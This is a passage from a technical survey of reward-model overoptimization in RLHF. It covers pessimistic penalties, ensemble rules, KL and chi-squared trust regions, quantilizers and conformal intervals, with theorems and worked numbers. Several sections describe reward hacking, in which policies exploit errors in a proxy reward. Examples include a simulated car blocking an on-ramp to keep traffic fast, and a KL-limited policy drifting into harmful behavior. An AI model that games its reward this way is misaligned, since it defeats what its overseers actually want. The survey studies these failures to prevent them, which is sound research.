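| (4, 0) | 2.0 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| (3, 1) | 2.0 | 0.52 | 1.48 |
| (0, 5) | 2.5 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

Plain optimization picks the third response, and pessimism picks the first.

Capping the penalty at 0.5 gives a trusted region, the ellipse (x/10)² + y² ≤ 1, which extends ten units from the baseline in the first direction and one in the second. Checking whether a response is inside requires only its features and those of the rated pairs. If the assumptions hold, every score inside is within 0.5 of the truth relative to the baseline, so the difference between any two of these scores is off by at most 1. A certificate needs both this membership test and this error bound, but computing them takes more work because Zhu and colleagues leave a constant in f unspecified. Another factor in f grows exponentially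 with the largest score the model allows, from about 5 when scores stay within ±1 to about 150 when they reach ±5, because raters who nearly always agree on a pair reveal little about how far apart its scores are.

The plain fit can fail badly even when the linear model is right. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which the best policy for θ̂ loses at least 0.1 in expectation no matter how many comparisons raters supply, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on pessimism by more than a constant factor over all problems with similar coverage.

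### Where the linear model carries the weight

In the earlier example of prose and lists, no comparison covers the feature that marks a list, so Σ is zero in that direction. The penalty there never falls below a fixed multiple of the largest weight the model allows, however many ratings are collected. The penalty applies to differences from the baseline v, so lists are heavily penalized if v is a prose response, and prose is heavily penalized if v is a list. The theorem holds for either baseline, but the choice determines which group of policies the result competes with. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

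A wrong model is more dangerous than a missing comparison, because the ellipsoid can expand even when no one has rated a new kind of response. Since f falls as 1/√n, collecting four times as many comparisons of similar responses doubles the ellipsoid's width in every direction. This is right if the reward is linear, because better estimates of the weights improve predictions everywhere. But suppose the first feature is length, and readers stop preferring longer answers at some length beyond the rated data. In the example above, each unit of length adds 0.5 to the estimated reward and 0.05 to the penalty, so the penalized reward rises by 0.45 per unit without limit. Pessimism with this penalty would produce the same endless answers that Gao and colleagues described for an ordinary proxy.

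A more flexible model avoids this mistake but needs more comparisons. In the most flexible model, every response has its own weight, and Σ becomes the Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the comparison graph. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) use this matrix to derive a penalty κ for each response, which is larger for responses that raters rarely compared. Their theorem requires a connected graph. To get the pessimistic policy, they multiply each response's probability under the usual KL-penalized optimum by exp(−κ/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 cuts a response's relative probability by a factor of about 150. In a small gridworld, the penalty raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609. Their language model test used a different penalty, based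 on how clearly the model separated the two responses in a pair, and preference accuracy stayed at 58%.

Neural reward models fall between these extremes, and their features usually change during training, so neither formula applies to them. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks and point to heuristics, including penalties for moving away from the original policy.

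### One formula for several ensemble rules

A common substitute for Γ is disagreement between several reward models trained on the same task. Practitioners have combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three come from a single effective reward,

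r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the expectation runs over the possible rewards of one response. To derive it, they imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. When β is very large, the adversary can afford no change and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the minimum. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/2β.

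If eight of ten reward models score a response 5 and the other two score it 0, the mean score is 4 and the variance is also 4.

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −16.00 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below the ten models' lowest, which no distribution over their scores could justify.

The formula simplifies the choice of rule, but it doesn't produce a valid bound in the sense of Jin and colleagues. If β is 1 and the reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.125, a quarter of a standard deviation. The true reward then falls below r̃ about 40% of the time, even if the distribution is perfectly calibrated. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, but they note that the two need not match.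 They also derive a Bayesian version with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. Pessimism is therefore an additional choice that does not follow from treating the reward as uncertain.

Any error in the distribution used to compute the effective reward also affects the effective reward. A variance estimated from five models has a typical relative error of 71%. If all five models make the same mistake, their scores will be wrong but nearly identical, so the penalty will be close to zero.

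### Pessimism without knowing who wrote the responses

Preference datasets often contain responses from many models, some of them proprietary, so the developer can't compute how likely each response was. This undermines methods such as chi-squared preference optimization, whose guarantee assumes that the rated responses came from the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which uses an ensemble instead. PEPO splits the comparisons into L disjoint subsets and trains one policy on each, using a slightly cautious version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any ensemble member assigns, after an adjustment that puts the members on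 a common scale.

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so PEPO draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest value any member gives it divided by the drawn member's value. Sampling takes longer when the members disagree.

Splitting the data makes the members' errors independent. The minimum is a safe underestimate as long as at least one member underestimates, and the chance that none does shrinks exponentially with L. Barla and colleagues proved that the shortfall against any comparison policy is on the order of

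√( C · e^R · X · A² / N ),

up to logarithmic factors, where C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient (here an average ratio instead of a maximum), R is the largest possible reward, X is the number of prompts and A the number of responses. A penalty for leaving the reference policy counts against both policies.

The proof covers only the tabular case, where nothing learned about one prompt or response carries over to another. With 1,000 prompts, 100 responses and R = 5, the factor e^R · X · A² is about 1.5 billion, and N would have to be larger than that. The theorem also requires 67 ensemble members for a 5% failure rate. In the paper's experiments on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two or three members were enough to stop the win rate from falling during training, and for two of the three models a larger ensemble did worse because each member was trained on less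 data. At its best, PEPO based on Llama beat the initial model on 76% of prompts, against 71% for chi-squared preference optimization. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because the experiments used far fewer members than it requires and approximated the sampling rule token by token. Barla and colleagues list a guarantee for general policy classes with an unknown data distribution as an open question.

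### Costs that no offline method avoids

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved a limit on how closely any method can recover the ideal KL-penalized policy if it learns only from n comparisons between responses drawn from a fixed base policy. In the worst case, the error in its parameters is at least on the order of √(C/n), with a further factor for the number of responses. C grows roughly as e^R, where R caps the distance between the parameters of the ideal policy and those of the base policy. Raising R from 5 to 10 multiplies the comparisons needed for a given accuracy by about 150. The hard cases are base policies that almost never produce the responses the learner has to judge. Collecting new ratings in rounds, on responses from the policy being trained, avoids this limit.

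A KL penalty can partly replace pessimism, but the bound on the data needed then includes an exponential factor. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, studied Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from recorded steps. With a KL penalty of weight 1/η and no pessimism, the data needed to come within ε of the optimum grow as 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². The exponential factor is e^(ηH(H+1)), where H is the number of steps. For a single step with a penalty weight of 0.1, it is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

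The single-step case shows where this factor comes from. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any two KL-penalized optimal policies assign a given response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). Data that cover one of these policies therefore cover all of them, but up to e^(2η) times more thinly. Adding pessimism removes the exponential factor and keeps the 1/ε rate. With or without pessimism, the data must still cover the optimal policy.

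### What the guarantee covers

Given a correct model class and a valid penalty, pessimism certifies that the policy performs comparably to the best policy the data cover well, but individual reward estimates can still be badly wrong. Suppose response A has a true reward of 0.5, an estimate of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.05, while B has a true reward of 0.1, an estimate of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.85. Both penalties are valid, and the penalized rewards are 0.45 and 0.05, so the policy correctly chooses A. But B's estimate is off by 0.8, and using the estimates to filter or rank responses would wrongly favor B.

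A penalty of 1 on every response is always valid for rewards between 0 and 1, but it guarantees only that the loss is at most 2, which is trivially true. Any smaller penalty relies on an assumption, such as linearity, which the ratings cannot confirm.

The standard of comparison can also be low. If every well-covered answer to a medical question is mediocre, a mediocre answer satisfies the theorem. The guarantee is also an average over prompts. Suppose the penalty on the comparison policy's responses is 0.02 for 99% of prompts and 1 for the rest. The average loss is then at most 0.06, but the policy could still give the worst possible answer to every prompt in the remaining 1%.

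## Theorems and scaling tests on trust regions: how far a policy may move from its reference

Pessimism needs a valid uncertainty estimate for each response, which is hard to get from a neural reward model. A trust region needs less, because it only limits how far the policy as a whole may move from a reference policy, which a developer can check by comparing the two policies' probabilities. But the theorems that made trust regions popular assume that the reward is correct. Accounting for reward error requires a different argument, which allows much less movement unless one assumes that large errors are very rare.

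### Small steps under a correct reward

Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). An agent that follows a policy π can estimate which actions would have done better in the states it visited. If it adopts all these improvements at once, it may reach other states, where its estimates are of little use. Kakade and Langford therefore mix the two policies, using the new one with probability α and π otherwise. The expected gain grows as α and the loss from visiting different states grows as α², so a small enough step helps whenever the new actions really are better in the old states.

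*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), known as TRPO, replaced the mixture with a limit on KL divergence. Its bound for a new policy π′ is

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² · KL_max.

Here L(π′) is the return that π′ would earn if it visited the same states as π, ε is the largest advantage or disadvantage of any action, γ is the discount factor, and KL_max is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the constant in front of KL_max is 39,600, which would allow only tiny steps. In practice, TRPO instead limits the average divergence of each update to a value such as 0.01. PPO, the algorithm used in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, approximates this limit with a simpler rule.

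The return in this bound is computed from whatever reward the training run uses. If that reward is learned, the theorem guarantees an increase in the learned return but not in the true return. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, γ is 0 and the penalty disappears, because the policy can't change which prompts it receives. The theorem then permits a step of any size.

TRPO's region also moves with the policy, since each update starts from the result of the last. Suppose a policy draws its actions from a Gaussian, and every update shifts the mean in the same direction at a divergence of 0.01. After a thousand updates, the divergence from the starting point is 10,000, because it grows with the square of the distance the mean has moved. The usual RLHF penalty avoids this by measuring divergence from a fixed reference policy, but the penalty has to be justified by the reward model's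 errors.

### The error a policy picks up by moving

As before, e(y) is the model's score minus the true reward. Write w(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) between the new policy's probability and the reference policy's. Moving from the reference to π changes the average error by

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = E_ref[(w − 1)(e − ē)],

where ē is the average error under the reference policy. Subtracting ē changes nothing, because w − 1 averages to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

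E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ sd_ref(e) · √χ²(π‖π_ref).

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. The scored improvement can exceed the true improvement by at most the right-hand side.

If the reward's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the divergence is 4, the bound is 0.5 × √4 = 1, so a scored improvement of 1.4 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.4. No better bound is possible from these two numbers alone. For example, a policy has a divergence of 4 if it keeps only a fifth of the reference policy's output, by probability, and makes everything in that fifth five times as likely. If the error is 1 above average on that fifth and 0.25 below average on the rest, its standard deviation is 0.5, and moving to this policy raises the average error by exactly 1.

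This bound suits learned rewards because a constant offset in the scores does not affect it, and because raters could estimate the standard deviation by judging a fresh sample from the reference policy. However, it does not certify any single response, and a policy can concentrate very little before the bound becomes too loose to be useful. For example, a policy that always gives one response with a reference probability of one in a million has a divergence of about a million, so the bound permits an error of 500. The spikes in the worst-case theorems of Fluri and colleagues can still exist, but a policy has to leave the region to exploit one fully.

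### KL divergence and thin tails

Most RLHF training penalizes KL divergence instead, but chi-squared divergence can be very large even when KL divergence is modest, because 1 + χ² ≥ e^KL. At a KL divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), χ² is at least 22,000. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error bound above is then at least 74.

A useful bound at that distance needs an assumption about how rare large errors are. For any t > 0,

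E_π[e − ē] ≤ (KL + log E_ref[exp(t(e − ē))]) / t.

If the errors have tails as thin as those of a Gaussian with standard deviation s, the logarithm is at most t²s²/2. The best choice of t then gives a bound of s√(2KL), which is 2.2 for s = 0.5 and a KL of 10 nats.

The KL and chi-squared bounds can differ widely under best-of-N sampling. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below the selected one. Without selection u is uniform, and with selection its density is N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the KL divergence, log N − (N−1)/N, which is the formula Gao and colleagues used. The chi-squared divergence is (N−1)²/(2N−1). For N = 1,000, the KL divergence is 5.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 499. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL bound allows an error of 1.7 and the chi-squared bound allows 11.2.

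The thin-tail assumption is essential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed error some policies reach arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true utility than the base model, despite a KL penalty. For example, if errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, their standard deviation is only 0.87. Consider a policy that follows the reference except once in a thousand responses, when it picks one whose error exceeds a million. The reference produces such responses with probability 10⁻¹⁸, yet the KL divergence is only 0.03 nats, while the average error rises by about 1,000. If the policy instead picks an error above a billion once in ten thousand responses, the divergence falls to 0.005 nats and the added error rises to about 100,000. The chi-squared divergence of the first policy is about 10¹², so a chi-squared limit of 4 would rule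 it out.

Kwa and colleagues found that when the error is light-tailed, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high utility as the KL penalty weakens. They also adapted a discrete optimization method to measure the tails of reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. This is encouraging for current practice, though they warn that future sources of reward could behave differently. A developer can't determine whether the tails are light by sampling, because the relevant errors are too rare to show up in a sample.

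### Correlated proxies

A developer is more likely to know how well scores correlate with ratings than the standard deviation of the error. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward by its correlation ρ > 0 with the true reward, over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In one example, a traffic simulator uses average speed as the proxy. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The optimized policy parks an automated car on the on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast but blocks the cars behind it.

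Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 − ρ², and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to that part gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

Every term on the right-hand side is measurable if ρ can be estimated from rated behavior of the base policy. A reward model with low squared error on that behavior has a high ρ, since Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an error of at most 20% of the true reward's variance implies a correlation of at least 0.8.

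The table below shows the guarantee for best-of-N with ρ = 0.8 and Gaussian scores. The last column replaces the chi-squared penalty with the KL bound, assuming the unexplained part of the score has Gaussian tails.

| N | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain (chi-squared) | Guaranteed true gain (KL, thin tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
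| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 3.3 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 15.3 | 2.07 | none | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 3.24 | none | 1.47 |

Without the tail assumption, the guarantee peaks around N = 4 to 8 and vanishes by N = 32. True reward doesn't necessarily fall over that range. For example, if the true and proxy rewards are jointly Gaussian, the true gain is 0.8 times the proxy gain at every N. The bound must also hold in much worse cases, which it can't distinguish from the Gaussian one.

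The guarantee can also fail to certify any improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive lower bound. Optimizing the bound still prevents reward hacking there, because the optimizer can always return the base policy, whose lower bound is zero.

### Comparing the states a policy visits

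The divergence in this theorem compares occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that two policies visit over time. The usual penalty compares only the action probabilities in each state, but small differences in action can lead to very different states over many steps. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to it in actions, while the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range.

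Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem affects essentially every penalty on action distributions, including KL and chi-squared, however one scales it. In their construction, the base policy leaves a good state for a bad one with a small probability at each step, and the proxy wrongly rewards the bad state. With γ = 0.99, that probability is 1%. Doubling it to 2% produces a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats per step in the good state, but the policy spends a third more time in the bad one. The two kinds of divergence are the same for chatbots that give a single response, but they generally differ for agents that use tools over many steps, because the environment responds unpredictably.

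Nobody can compute an occupancy ratio exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and used its output as an estimate of the log ratio. They ran five environments with five random seeds each. The chatbot had a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. These are median true rewards, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

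| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

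Without a penalty, optimization did serious damage in every environment. Penalizing occupancy helped most in the glucose simulator, where the action penalty did not help. For the chatbot, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the spread between seeds under KL. Each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, so the table shows that a good trust region exists in these environments, but not that a developer without the true reward would find it. The chatbot row has no last entry because optimization could exploit the gold model too.

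### Building the chi-squared penalty into training

Huang and colleagues' *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, which supplied the single-policy guarantee mentioned earlier, adds the chi-squared penalty to DPO with a one-line change. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β into r = β log w plus a constant for each prompt. It then substitutes β log w for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss, which lets it train the policy directly on comparisons. Chi-squared preference optimization instead substitutes β(w + log w), where the added w comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, and the reward can't then be recovered from the ratio w.

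With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets the policy make a response up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as the reference does, while the combined penalty keeps that ratio below 11. The combined penalty also makes the method pessimistic without estimating any uncertainty, because the optimized policy's error grows as the square root of its divergence, while the penalty grows in proportion to the divergence. Past some divergence, the penalty exceeds the error, so error alone can't make moving further worthwhile.

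An example with four responses shows how DPO and chi-squared preference optimization differ. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the ratings don't show which is which. The fourth is common and has a reward of 0. With 100 comparisons, each rare response has a reference probability of 0.005. If the fitted reward swaps the values of the two rare responses, then at β = 0.1 DPO gives about 60% of the probability to the worthless rare response and 40% to the safe one. Chi-squared preference optimization gives them about 3% and 93%, respectively.

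In a summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as judge, the chi-squared version of DPO and DPO itself had similar win rates under a standard setup, at 56.5% and 55.8%. After four passes through the data, the rates fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. With four passes and a penalty ten times weaker, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. The chi-squared penalty made the decline much smaller but did not prevent it. The best penalty strength, β, depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, and that coverage is unknown.

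The same penalty also works without any training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how good a response one can select using a fixed reward model with root-mean-square error ε under the base policy. No method can guarantee a loss below ¼ε√C in the worst case, where C is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the policy one wants to match. Best-of-N has a weaker guarantee because a larger N makes a good response more likely to appear among the draws but also increases an error term of order ε√N. Even at the best N, the guarantee is only of order (Cε²)^(1/3), up to logarithms. With C = 5 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 0.23, compared with 0.11 for ε√C.

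The alternative method samples from the policy that is optimal under the chi-squared penalty. It draws N responses and uses their scores to find a cutoff λ, then draws again and accepts each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. Above the cutoff, a response's chances therefore rise linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty they would rise exponentially. The penalty weight controls how far the policy moves from its reference, and N controls only how precisely the method samples. On grade-school math problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then declined as N grew, while the new method's accuracy leveled off. The theorem guarantees a lower bound that doesn't fall as N grows, but accuracy above that bound can still drop toward it.

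### Capping the probability ratio

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed a simpler limit. A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by score and draws at random from the top fraction q. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q, even if the reward model ignores that harm completely. If the reference policy causes serious harm once in a million responses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000.

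The earlier policy that kept a fifth of the reference output is a quantilizer with q = 0.2 if that fifth is the top-scoring one. A quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1, but the cap gives a much better bound on rare harm. For the one-in-a-million harm at q = 0.01, the chi-squared bound allows a rate of about one in 100. Best-of-N has a similar cap, since no response becomes more than N times as likely. Calibration on labeled cases can help choose the cap, as in some conformal methods.

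A cap has to apply to a complete plan, because an agent that doubles the probability of its chosen action at each of 20 steps makes the whole sequence about a million times as likely. The guarantee also depends on the reference policy. A quantilizer based on people's ordinary behavior can cause harm at up to 1/q times their ordinary rate, and it can't find a plan they would never have produced.

### How much movement the ratings can support

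These bounds treat the reward model as given, but its error depends on how many ratings it was trained on. Aouad and colleagues connect the two in the joint law mentioned earlier. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt.

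The first half of the proof applies the KL inequality above to the true reward instead of the error. If true rewards are Gaussian under the reference policy, no policy within K nats of it can gain more than σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the true reward. The second half bounds the gain by the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The ratings carry no information about any other response, so the best strategy is to pick the best of the rated responses that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of 2pM Gaussian draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons achieves the same rate up to a constant.

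The law suggests a budget of about log(pM) nats, since moving further gains no more reward and a smaller budget would forgo some. For 300,000 comparisons, this is 12.6 nats if every rated response is relevant to every prompt, but 5.7 if only one in a thousand is. A developer can't simply look up the budget, because p is a stylized stand-in for how well ratings carry over between prompts. The theorem also doesn't predict where true reward starts to fall. In its construction, the proxy equals the expected true reward given the ratings, so the two agree on average for every policy and overoptimization can't occur.

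To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with each proxy, for N up to 8,192, or 8.0 nats. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, against 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are hard to separate because a 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the larger proxies, √(log M) predicted significantly better when the labels had no noise. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits explained around 95% of the variance, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

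Only the dependence on M comes from these fits, while the dependence on K rests on the theorem and on the earlier curves of Gao and colleagues. Under the law, returns diminish steeply, since squaring the number of relevant comparisons only doubles the useful KL budget and raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

### When the reference policy is not what people rated

Every bound on reward error in this section depends on the error under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues define correlation over the base policy's behavior, both chi-squared methods assume low error on responses from the reference policy, and Aouad and colleagues sampled the rated responses from it. In many real pipelines, other models wrote the rated responses, so the error on those responses isn't the error under the reference policy.

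In the example of prose and lists, suppose only one rated response in a thousand is a list, while the reference policy writes lists half the time. The reward model is right about prose and overrates every list by 10. On held-out data from the same source as the ratings, the standard deviation of the error is 0.32. A policy that switches entirely to lists has a chi-squared divergence of 1 from the reference, so a developer who used the held-out figure would certify that the scored gain is overstated by at most 0.32. The actual overstatement is 5. The theorem still holds, because the standard deviation under the reference policy is 5, which gives a bound of 5, but the developer can't tell this from the held-out data.

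One remedy is to measure divergence from the rated data instead. The switch to lists then has a divergence of 999, far above any reasonable limit. But calculating this divergence requires the probability of each response under the process that produced the data, which is often unavailable. Another remedy is to have raters judge a fresh sample from the reference policy and use their ratings to estimate the learned reward's error on that sample. A few dozen ratings would reveal the problem with lists if they compared lists with prose, but they would still miss an equally large error on something the reference policy rarely writes.

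A subtler gap appears when the reference policy imitates someone trustworthy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the base policies of language models are predictors of human text, and that a policy can stay close to such a predictor without staying close to what people would do. In an unprecedented situation, a good predictor is uncertain, so it spreads its probability over many continuations, including some that no trusted person would choose.

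Cohen and colleagues show how a KL limit can fail to prevent harmful behavior when the reference policy is an idealized Bayesian predictor that gives more weight to simpler explanations of its data. One possible explanation is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then follow a simple, harmful rule. The training data contain nothing from after the event, so they provide no evidence against this explanation. If it takes 50 bits more to describe than the ordinary one, switching to the harmful rule adds about 35 nats of KL divergence in total, whether the policy follows the rule for ten steps or a million. A KL limit loose enough for useful work over a long task could easily allow that. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, although they considered the systems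 of the time too weak to show the exact failure.

They propose changing the reference policy and keeping the penalty. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages over its explanations, so one plausible explanation is enough to make an action likely. Their cautious predictor gives an action substantial probability only if all the sufficiently plausible explanations do, and it asks for help when they disagree. Apart from a small chance of error, the probability it gives each action then stays below the probability that the trusted person would take it, and keeping a policy close to this predictor does limit harmful behavior. The construction is still theoretical, and nobody has an efficient way to build such a predictor at the scale of a language model.

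## Conformal methods: finite-sample guarantees and the shift the optimizer causes

Most of the bounds so far rest on an assumption about the reward or its errors that ratings cannot confirm, such as linearity or thin tails. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, needs no such assumption. It uses held-out ratings to put an interval around each score, and the interval contains the actual rating as often as the developer chooses, however poor the reward model is. But it assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Optimization breaks this assumption because an optimizer picks new cases for their high scores. Statisticians have found ways to restore the guarantee, but nobody appears to have applied the most complete one to a learned reward.

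### Ninety-nine held-out ratings

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on numerical ratings and keeps 99 rated responses out of training. For an error rate of 10%, the procedure is:

1. Score the 99 responses and record the gap between each score and its rating, ignoring the sign.
2. Sort the gaps and take the 90th smallest. In general, the rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the error rate and n the number of held-out cases.
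3. For a new response, report the score plus or minus that gap.

If the 90th smallest gap is 0.8 and a new response scores 3.1, the interval runs from 2.3 to 3.9.

The proof uses only the ranks of the gaps. The new response also has a gap, not yet observed, which brings the total to 100. If the cases are exchangeable, the new gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The interval contains the new rating when the new gap is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90% (or slightly more if there are ties). This argument holds however the reward model works, although a poor model gets wide intervals.

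A 90% interval is infinite with fewer than nine held-out cases, because the required rank exceeds the number of gaps. A finite interval with a 1% error rate needs at least 99 cases. The 90% hit rate is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases, called calibration sets. With 99 cases, the hit rate from any one set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

### Average coverage and coverage for each response

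The guarantee also averages over responses. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's response to a drug and is right for 95% of patients. The doctor could still be wrong about every patient under 25, provided the ranges are right for more than 95% of older patients. Similarly, if one rated response in twenty is a list, 90% intervals can miss the rating of every list and still cover 90% of ratings overall.

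A stronger guarantee would promise a 90% chance of success for each response separately. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method that achieves it for all distributions must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. This is because the calibration set almost never contains that exact input, and without some smoothness the ratings could jump there. The spikes in the worst-case theorems cause the same difficulty.

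One compromise is to require a 95% hit rate only within groups that make up at least a tenth of the population. A developer can get this by cutting the overall error rate to 0.5%, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this with intervals that are essentially shorter on average. To protect groups as small as one response in a thousand at a 10% error rate, the overall rate has to be 0.01%, and the developer then needs at least 9,999 held-out ratings to get a finite interval. More useful intervals are possible if the developer restricts the groups in advance, for example to neighborhoods of similar inputs.

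The interval also covers a single new rating, including the rater's noise, whereas the true reward is closer to an average over raters. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for intervals around the mean or median outcome at a given input.

### What best-of-100 does to a 90% interval

Suppose reward errors follow a standard normal distribution and are unrelated to true quality. A well-calibrated 90% interval then extends 1.645 on either side of the score. If 100 responses are equally good, best-of-100 sampling selects the one with the largest error. The interval contains that response's true reward only if all 100 errors are below 1.645, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

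Real responses differ in quality, so a high score can reflect a good response, which reduces the effect. The table compares a case where all responses are equally good with one where true quality varies as much as the errors do.

| Responses drawn | Hit rate, equal quality | Hit rate, quality varies as much as error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 44% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 19% |

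The reward model and its calibration are the same in every row. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as a statistical problem and compares this shift to selective inference, the study of conclusions drawn after the data have influenced which question to ask.

Best-of-N raises no response's probability more than N-fold, so the error rate can grow by at most a factor of N. A developer who wants an error rate of at most 10% after best-of-100 can therefore calibrate at 0.1% on responses from the reference policy. This takes at least 999 ratings, and with normal errors the interval is only twice as wide as it would be at 10%. The same correction takes far more ratings for reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, the KL penalty allowed a 22,000-fold probability ratio, at which a finite interval would need over 220,000 ratings.

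### Conformal intervals inside RLHF

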